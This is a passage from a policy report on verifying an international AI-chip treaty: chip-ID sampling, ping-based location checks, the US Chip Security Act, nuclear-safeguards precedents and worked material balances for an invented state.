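| Chips missing | Share missing | Draws for a 95% chance |
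|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of chips missing. It barely depends on the length of the list, so 299 draws are also enough to detect 1% missing from ten million chips. But a fixed number of missing chips is harder to find in a longer list. If 10,000 were missing from ten million, the share would be 0.1% and inspectors would need 2,995 draws.

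The foundry's list covers chips worldwide, so inspectors can't tell from it which state should have a particular chip. To test one state, they would first have to use vendors' and customs records to work out which chips went there. A treaty body could avoid this step by testing all its members together. For each ID it drew from the list, it would check whether any member had declared that chip. If none had, investigators would trace the chip from its first buyer.

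If the treaty body had the foundry's complete list and every state's register, a computer could compare all the IDs. Inspectors would then need to sample only to check that declared chips were in the places listed.

Even if TSMC refused to hand over the complete list, the treaty body could still sample it. It could pick random positions, such as entry 4,112,907, and TSMC could use the Merkle tree to prove which chip was recorded at each one. For 299 draws, TSMC would reveal 299 records out of millions. The treaty body would need to know how many entries the list had, which Cankaya's version keeps from the public.

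Inspectors should give the state very little notice of which chips they have drawn for inspection. With a week's warning, the state could move those chips from a hidden data centre to a declared one.

### Scrapped, broken and resold chips

Some chips on the list will be missing for innocent reasons. The foundry assigns the IDs before packaging, so its list may include dies that never became part of a working chip. If 5% of dies are lost in packaging and the state has hidden 1% of its chips, a sample of 299 will contain about 15 lost dies and 3 hidden chips. Inspectors should therefore draw their sample from a list of finished packages, which the packaging firm would have to supply.

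Broken chips are a bigger problem. If 5% of chips fail each year, about 14% of those made three years ago will no longer work. A sample of 299 would include about 43 broken chips, and perhaps three hidden ones. The state could claim that all 46 were broken and that it had thrown them away.

This excuse wouldn't work if owners had to keep broken chips until an inspector certified their destruction, as the MIRI draft requires. The state would then have to produce all 46. A badly damaged chip might not return its ID, in which case inspectors would have to rely on the markings on its package, which are easier to fake.

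Owners can't show inspectors chips that they scrapped before the treaty. Inspectors could deal with this by sampling each year's production separately. Few owners would have had a good reason to scrap a chip made last year, so a missing recent chip would be much more suspicious than a missing old one. Recent chips also provide most of the world's computing capacity.

Resold chips are easier to account for if the owners have kept records. The seller names the buyer, and inspectors ask the buyer to show the chip with that ID. They could be unable to do this if the buyer is in a country outside the treaty. Moving a chip between countries wouldn't make inspectors count it twice. If some of Megaspeed's chips went from Malaysia to Indonesia, customs may have counted them twice, but each ID would still appear only once on the foundry's list.

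### Checking a chip's location remotely

Visiting thousands of chips would be slow and expensive, so researchers have proposed checking their locations over the internet. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

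An early study by the think tank IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found that software for these checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap, and suggested combining the checks with a central chip registry. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more cautious. It judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argued that policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

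CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It preferred ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over video inspections, mailing chips in for examination and inventory software. It also recommended making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That organisation would in effect keep a chip registry.

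To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that an independent company certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers. This might work for export controls, but China would probably not accept it in a treaty, which would need an operator that both governments trust.

A location check works only on chips that reply, so it can't find one that is switched off, packed in a crate or cut off from outside networks. Avellar notes that the method gives little information during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has installed the chips. A smuggler can also stop a chip in Shanghai from replying. The owner might then have to explain why it didn't reply, but nobody would know where the chip was.

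Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia reported in November 2026 that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is only about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold outside China by late 2025. Coverage should grow now that Nvidia requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, but Nvidia plans to continue its site visits.

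Location checks would be more useful to a treaty body that also had a list of the chips that should reply. Suppose a state should have a million chips, and 950,000 of them reply from the right places. If the state has hidden 10,000 chips, they will make up 20% of the 50,000 that don't reply. Inspectors would need to draw only 14 chips from those 50,000 for a 95% chance of picking a hidden one, compared with 299 if they drew from the full million. They would still have to distinguish hidden chips from those that were broken or in storage.

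### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make checks like these part of American export controls. Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

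In early December 2026 it was still a bill. Its supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills, and that congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days.

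The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism need not be inside the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, lists on-site audits or inventories, ping-based checks, certificates from American companies that all their chips are accounted for, and other methods the department approves. Some of these would be more useful to a treaty body than others. An inventory could record every chip's ID, whereas a certificate might contain only a company's assurance.

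In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. Rehman points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The sampling calculation above has the same weakness if the state knows in advance which chips it will have to show.

Chip companies have made the opposite complaint, that the bill demands too much. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's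 *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

This is one supporter's account of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence by itself. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for some customers. That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general, though they may still be difficult in some data centres. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

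Nvidia has also campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing. A ping-based check needs neither, because it only has to measure how quickly the chip responds.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location reveals little about who uses it. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious problem for export controls but a smaller one for checking declarations, because Singapore should declare the chip either way.

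The bill's limited coverage is a larger problem for a treaty. The bill applies to chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, and it would probably not cover most chips exported before the rules take effect. It also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. China would want the same checks on those chips before it relied on an American declaration.

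## What the cases share, and a worked balance for one state

Until foundries publish their lists of chip identifiers and states declare those identifiers too, a treaty body will have to compare totals, as inspectors and researchers did in the earlier cases.

| Case | Records compared | Gap | Main source of error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant | Plutonium in the books and in the plant | 69 kg | Powder stuck in gloveboxes | Under 10 kg after the operator cleaned them out |
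| Tokai reprocessing plant | Reactor calculations and measured plutonium | 206 kg | Waste and reactor calculations | New estimates explained all but 59 kg |
| THORP | Fuel received and liquid measured | At least 160 kg | A leaking pipe | Closed when staff found the leak |
| South Africa | Declared uranium and operating records | About two bombs' worth, by an outside estimate | Unmeasured tails | Closed with old records and former staff |
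| North Korea | Declared plutonium and samples | Unknown, perhaps several kilograms | No access to waste or reactor core | Open |
| Iraq | Suppliers' sales and stored growth medium | 17 of 39 tonnes | No reliable record of use or destruction | Iraq admitted the programme, but UNSCOM never closed the balance |
| Chemical trade | Exporters' and importers' declarations | About 70% of transfers | Definitions and clerical mistakes | Little change since 2012 |
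| World chip output | Estimated sales and known owners | Roughly 1 million of 20 million H100e | Prices and unnamed owners | Open |
| Huawei | Estimates from wafers, memory and other evidence | From 200,000 to 805,000 chips for 2025 | SMIC's use of its wafers | Open |
| Megaspeed | Customs entries and Nvidia's count | 50,000 of 136,000 chips | Incomplete lists of sales and sites | Open, with a census under way |
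| Smuggling to China | Known cases and dealers' sales | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | The share of smuggling detected | Open |

Every gap that was explained had a main cause other than random measurement error. At the Tokai fuel plant and in South Africa, the operators had not properly measured some of the material. In the chemical trade, two officials can apply different definitions to the same cargo. Repeating the same measurements would not have fixed either problem.

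In the cases where the gap closed, it closed because someone gained access to the material or the original records. North Korea refused that access, and the size of its gap is still unknown more than thirty years later. In the chip cases, the public has seen only fragments of the companies' records, so it is not surprising that those gaps are still open.

### An invented state's accounts

The state in this example and all its numbers are invented. The state has its own foundries but also imports chips. The figures are in thousands of chips and cover one year. Each sigma is the usual size of the error in that entry.

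| Entry | Chips (thousands) | Sigma | Sigma squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Domestic production | +300 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Imports | +500 | 10 | 100 |
| Exports | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Retirements | −80 | 20 | 400 |
| Expected holdings | 900 | 65 | 4,200 |

The import figure has a small error because foreign vendors have invoices for the chips they sold. The production figure has a larger error because outsiders have to estimate it from wafers and yields, as they do for SMIC. For retirements, the treaty body has only the state's disposal papers.

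The state declares 850,000 chips, so 50,000 are unaccounted for. By the same formula as for plutonium, sigma in thousands of chips is the square root of 4,200, or about 65. The gap is less than one sigma, and an honest state would show a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is about 107,000 chips. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the state would have to hide about 213,000 chips, nearly a quarter of its expected holdings.

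Production causes 86% of the variance, so that is where better records would help most. Suppose inspectors count finished packages as they leave the fabs, and also watch the destruction of old chips. If this cuts the production error from 60 to 3 and the retirement error from 20 to 4, sigma falls to 15:

| What inspectors monitor | Sigma | The 50,000 gap, in sigmas | Hidden chips needed for 95% detection |
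|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65 | 0.8 | 213,000 |
| Retirements only | 62 | 0.8 | 203,000 |
| Fabs only | 25 | 2.0 | 81,000 |
| Both | 15 | 3.3 | 49,000 |

Monitoring retirements is almost useless unless inspectors also monitor the fabs. Once they do both, counting production more carefully helps little, because most of the remaining error comes from the opening inventory and imports. Perfect figures for production and retirements would reduce sigma only from 15 to 14.

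The same gap of 50,000 chips is now much stronger evidence that the state is hiding chips. Suppose other governments had thought there was a 10% chance that the state was hiding 50,000 chips and a 90% chance that it was hiding none. The gap should raise their 10% estimate to only about 13% if sigma is 65,000 chips, but to about 97% if sigma is 15,000.

In practice, 97% would be too high, because large clerical mistakes are more common than the normal distribution implies. If there were also a 5% chance that someone had made an innocent mistake of exactly this size, the figure would fall to about 67%. The treaty body should therefore check the paperwork before it accuses anyone.

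If the treaty body enters the declared 850,000 chips as next year's opening inventory, the missing 50,000 drop out of the books, and next year's balance can close without them. The treaty body should keep the gap as a separate entry until someone explains it.

Fab monitoring is politically difficult because a state may not want foreign inspectors to learn its yields or how quickly it could make more chips. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this kind of reluctance reinforces itself. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which makes the other side less certain, so it asks for more access, and the first state becomes more worried about spying.

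### Biased and deliberate errors

Squaring the errors and adding them up is right only if they are independent. If one ministry supplied the figures for the opening inventory, production and retirements, it could have shaded all of them in the same direction. In the worst case, the errors would add directly, and the usual error would be 100,000 chips instead of 65,000 without monitoring, and 27,000 instead of 15,000 with it.

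A state can also choose its declaration to fit the records. Suppose the invented state made 360,000 chips, but outsiders estimated 300,000. It would then hold 960,000 chips, but it could declare 900,000 and hide the other 60,000 without creating a gap between its declaration and the records. It would only need to know what outsiders believed, and analysts often publish their estimates, as they have for Huawei.

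Company records are harder to falsify, but a government can pressure the companies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a census of existing chips based mainly on chip makers' records. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. But they doubt anyone could prove conclusively that no secret government data centres exist, partly because governments may be able to get companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records.

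Small tolerances can also add up. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker notes that the limit for each way of cheating has to be stricter than the limit for the whole system. If inspectors would miss 20,000 chips on each of the six routes in Baker's table, a state that used all six could hide 120,000. Random errors would partly cancel, but a cheating state would skew every figure in the same direction.

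Smuggled chips are a bigger problem than any of the errors in the invented accounts. CNAS (2025) estimated that they made up between 1% and 30% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 6%. The invented state recorded 800,000 new chips during the year. If the same shares applied to its chip count, about 51,000 more chips would have arrived unrecorded at the median estimate, with a range of 8,000 to 343,000.

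This also makes an error of 10,000 in the opening inventory look optimistic. If the true error were 60,000 because of past smuggling, sigma would be about 88 without monitoring. Inspectors at every fab and every scrapyard would cut it only to about 61 in the first balance, rather than 15. Inspectors would help more in later years, because the treaty body could compare changes in the declared stock with well-measured flows.

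### Adding up every state's chips

Smuggled chips are missing from the importer's accounts, but they should have been in the accounts of the country they came from. In the next example, the buyer is the invented state used earlier, and the seller and go-between are also invented. All recorded figures are exact. Someone has smuggled 60,000 chips from the go-between to the buyer, which declares none of them.

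| Thousands of chips | Seller | Go-between | Buyer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Production | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 2,300 |
| Imports | 0 | 420 | 500 | 920 |
| Exports | 900 | 0 | 20 | 920 |
| Retirements | 100 | 0 | 80 | 180 |
| Expected holdings | 2,000 | 520 | 900 | 3,420 |
| Declared holdings | 2,000 | 460 | 900 | 3,360 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

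The buyer's accounts balance perfectly, although it has the missing chips. The go-between's do not, although it may have known nothing about the smuggling.

If the go-between's customs office had recorded only 360,000 imports instead of 420,000, its gap would disappear as well, and all three national balances would close. The combined balance would still be 60,000 short. Every import is another member's export, so trade cancels out, and the treaty body can leave it out:

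*world chips unaccounted for = opening inventories + production − retirements − declared holdings*

This is a big advantage, given how badly exporters' and importers' figures match under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A worldwide balance wouldn't need customs data at all.

But the world balance is also less sensitive, because the totals are so large. By the earlier estimate, chip makers will have sold about 45 million H100e by the end of 2026. If the world balance had an error of just 1%, sigma would be 450,000 H100e, and about 1.5 million would have to be missing for a 95% chance of an alarm. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which is roughly 440 chips at $30,000 each.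 A loss that small could be detected only with records of individual chips.

The worldwide balance also can't show who has the missing chips. Baker notes that verification of a treaty with more than two members has to establish both that a violation occurred and who committed it. If the supply chain is secure enough to rule out unnoticed theft, Baker expects that investigators could usually trace a violation to a particular facility or vehicle, its owner and the host state. In the example, they would start with the go-between's importers and ask each one to show its chips.

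### States outside the treaty

If the go-between had never joined, the treaty body would have to subtract the 420,000 chips that members exported there. The two remaining members would then have expected holdings of 2.9 million, which matches what they declare. The buyer would still have its 60,000 smuggled chips, but neither the national nor the combined balance would show a gap.

Daley similarly argues that a treaty between the United States and China alone would depend on cooperation from other countries that host chips and cloud services. By the estimates in earlier sections, those countries hold about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity.

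One way to limit the problem is to sell non-members very few chips. The control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would forbid transfers to non-members by default. This would work well while members control nearly all production, but less well if a country with its own advanced fabs stayed out.

Another option is a procurement channel like the one in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Baker describes how Iran had to notify the UN Security Council and get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. If a chip treaty had such a channel, bringing a chip into a member state by any other route would itself be a violation. Inspectors who found one undeclared chip in a server rack could act on it even if the national totals matched. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes close to this by requiring at least 14 days' notice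 of every planned transfer, including domestic ones.

### How many chips should count as significant

Nuclear inspectors could base their significant quantity of 8 kg on how much plutonium a bomb needs. There is no comparable number for chips, because the right amount depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent.

For a treaty that limits training runs, the limit itself provides a starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in two others. The notes to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imply that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, and ignoring losses from splitting the work among sites, a state would need the following number of H100s to reach each limit in a year:

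| Banned size of training run (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 320 |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 |

No balance of national totals could detect 32 missing chips, or 320, but one might detect 32,000, the highest limit. If all the invented state's chips were H100s, monitoring its fabs and retirements would let inspectors detect 49,000 missing chips with 95% probability. To detect 32,000, they would also have to cut the errors in the opening inventory and imports from 10,000 chips to about 6,000 each.

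The number has to cover all of a state's hidden chips, not just the largest hidden cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that modern training methods could let developers exceed proposed limits by using many small, separate clusters, with some loss of efficiency. Rahman therefore recommends chip tracking and forensic accounting alongside rules on cluster size.

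The significant quantity would also shrink over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a significant quantity of 32,000 H100e would fall to about 10,700 after one year and 3,600 after two. Chips are improving too, so a treaty body should set the quantity in H100e. Each Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100e, so fewer than 13,000 of them would equal 32,000 H100s.

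For chips, unlike plutonium, the significant quantity could shrink while the error grew. If production continued under the treaty and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a 1% error would also grow 2.5-fold each year, while the significant quantity fell to a third of its previous level. The error would therefore grow 7.5-fold a year relative to the significant quantity. A treaty that stopped production would keep the error from growing. Otherwise, a balance of totals could become useless within a few years, and inspectors would have to rely on identifiers.

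Aarne and Petrie are less worried about better algorithms. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will also benefit from them, and can use stronger AI to defend against weaker systems. On this view, a treaty only has to control the most advanced development, and the significant quantity could stay at a fixed share of the largest legal projects. This seems reasonable for a treaty that allows AI development to continue, but it doesn't work for one that halts development, because a hidden project could then overtake everyone else.

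They also suggest that the computing power in unaccounted-for chips could probably be reduced to about the level of other marginal sources, such as gaming GPUs. Reducing it much further would achieve little, since anyone could buy gaming GPUs instead. But gaming GPUs are scattered among many owners, and a buyer who collected tens of thousands of them would be conspicuous. A stock of data-centre chips that one government already controls is therefore more dangerous than the same capacity in people's homes.

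Some published projections for chip tracing fall short of this standard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly with customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% of 20 million H100e is 300,000, more than nine times the 32,000 in the table.

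The treaty body also needs a deadline for detecting gaps. At the rate above, 100,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months, so an annual balance might reveal the gap only after the model was finished. Daley cautions that if other states detect a run after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn of it but get no advance warning. Quarterly balances would be safer, but paperwork delays in the chip supply chain, often two or three months long, would then cause more false gaps.

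### What to do with a gap that stays open

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. As Daley recounts, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

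Daley adds that opponents of a test ban could assume that cheating would be easy and then call the whole treaty unverifiable. Opponents of a chip treaty could do the same with the estimates of SMIC's output, for example by assuming that a third of its advanced wafers go into Ascends, when the middle estimate is 13%. Daley suggests making this harder by having a panel that both sides trust test the methods against agreed threats and publish the range of uncertainty. For chips, two governments could start by drawing up a trial balance for a country that imports all its chips.

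They should also agree in advance on how large a gap triggers an alarm. If 40 honest states each drew up one balance a year with a false alarm rate of 5%, about two would trigger an alarm each year. An alarm should therefore lead to questions before any penalty.

Questioning a state can expose false statements. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The IAEA also caught Iran in a statement that didn't match satellite pictures. For chips, the treaty body could ask for the serial numbers and disposal papers for the entries most likely to be wrong, and compare them with the vendors' records.

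If the answers don't explain the gap, inspectors need to check on site. According to Baker, the IAEA's special inspections are rare because states consider them appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. A chip treaty could avoid this by making an inspection automatic when a gap exceeds the agreed threshold for two balances in a row. The inspection would then be less of an accusation, because every member would face the same rule. The wait should be shorter for a very large gap, because the unaccounted-for chips could be enough for a banned training run before the second balance.

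Some chips will remain unaccounted for even after an honest search. The treaty body should report them as unexplained rather than hidden, but it can't ignore them. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the suspension of mutual market access. The MIRI draft would let the treaty body require a state to move its declared chips into fewer facilities, which would free inspectors to look elsewhere.

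A treaty that limits each state's total holdings could take the milder step of counting the unexplained chips against the state's limit until someone accounts for them. If the invented state had a limit of 900,000 chips, it could not add to the 850,000 it declared while 50,000 were still missing. This would reduce what a dishonest state gains by hiding chips, though an honest state with poor records would also lose some capacity. The penalty could shrink each year as the missing chips wore out, unless inspectors found evidence that someone was still using them.
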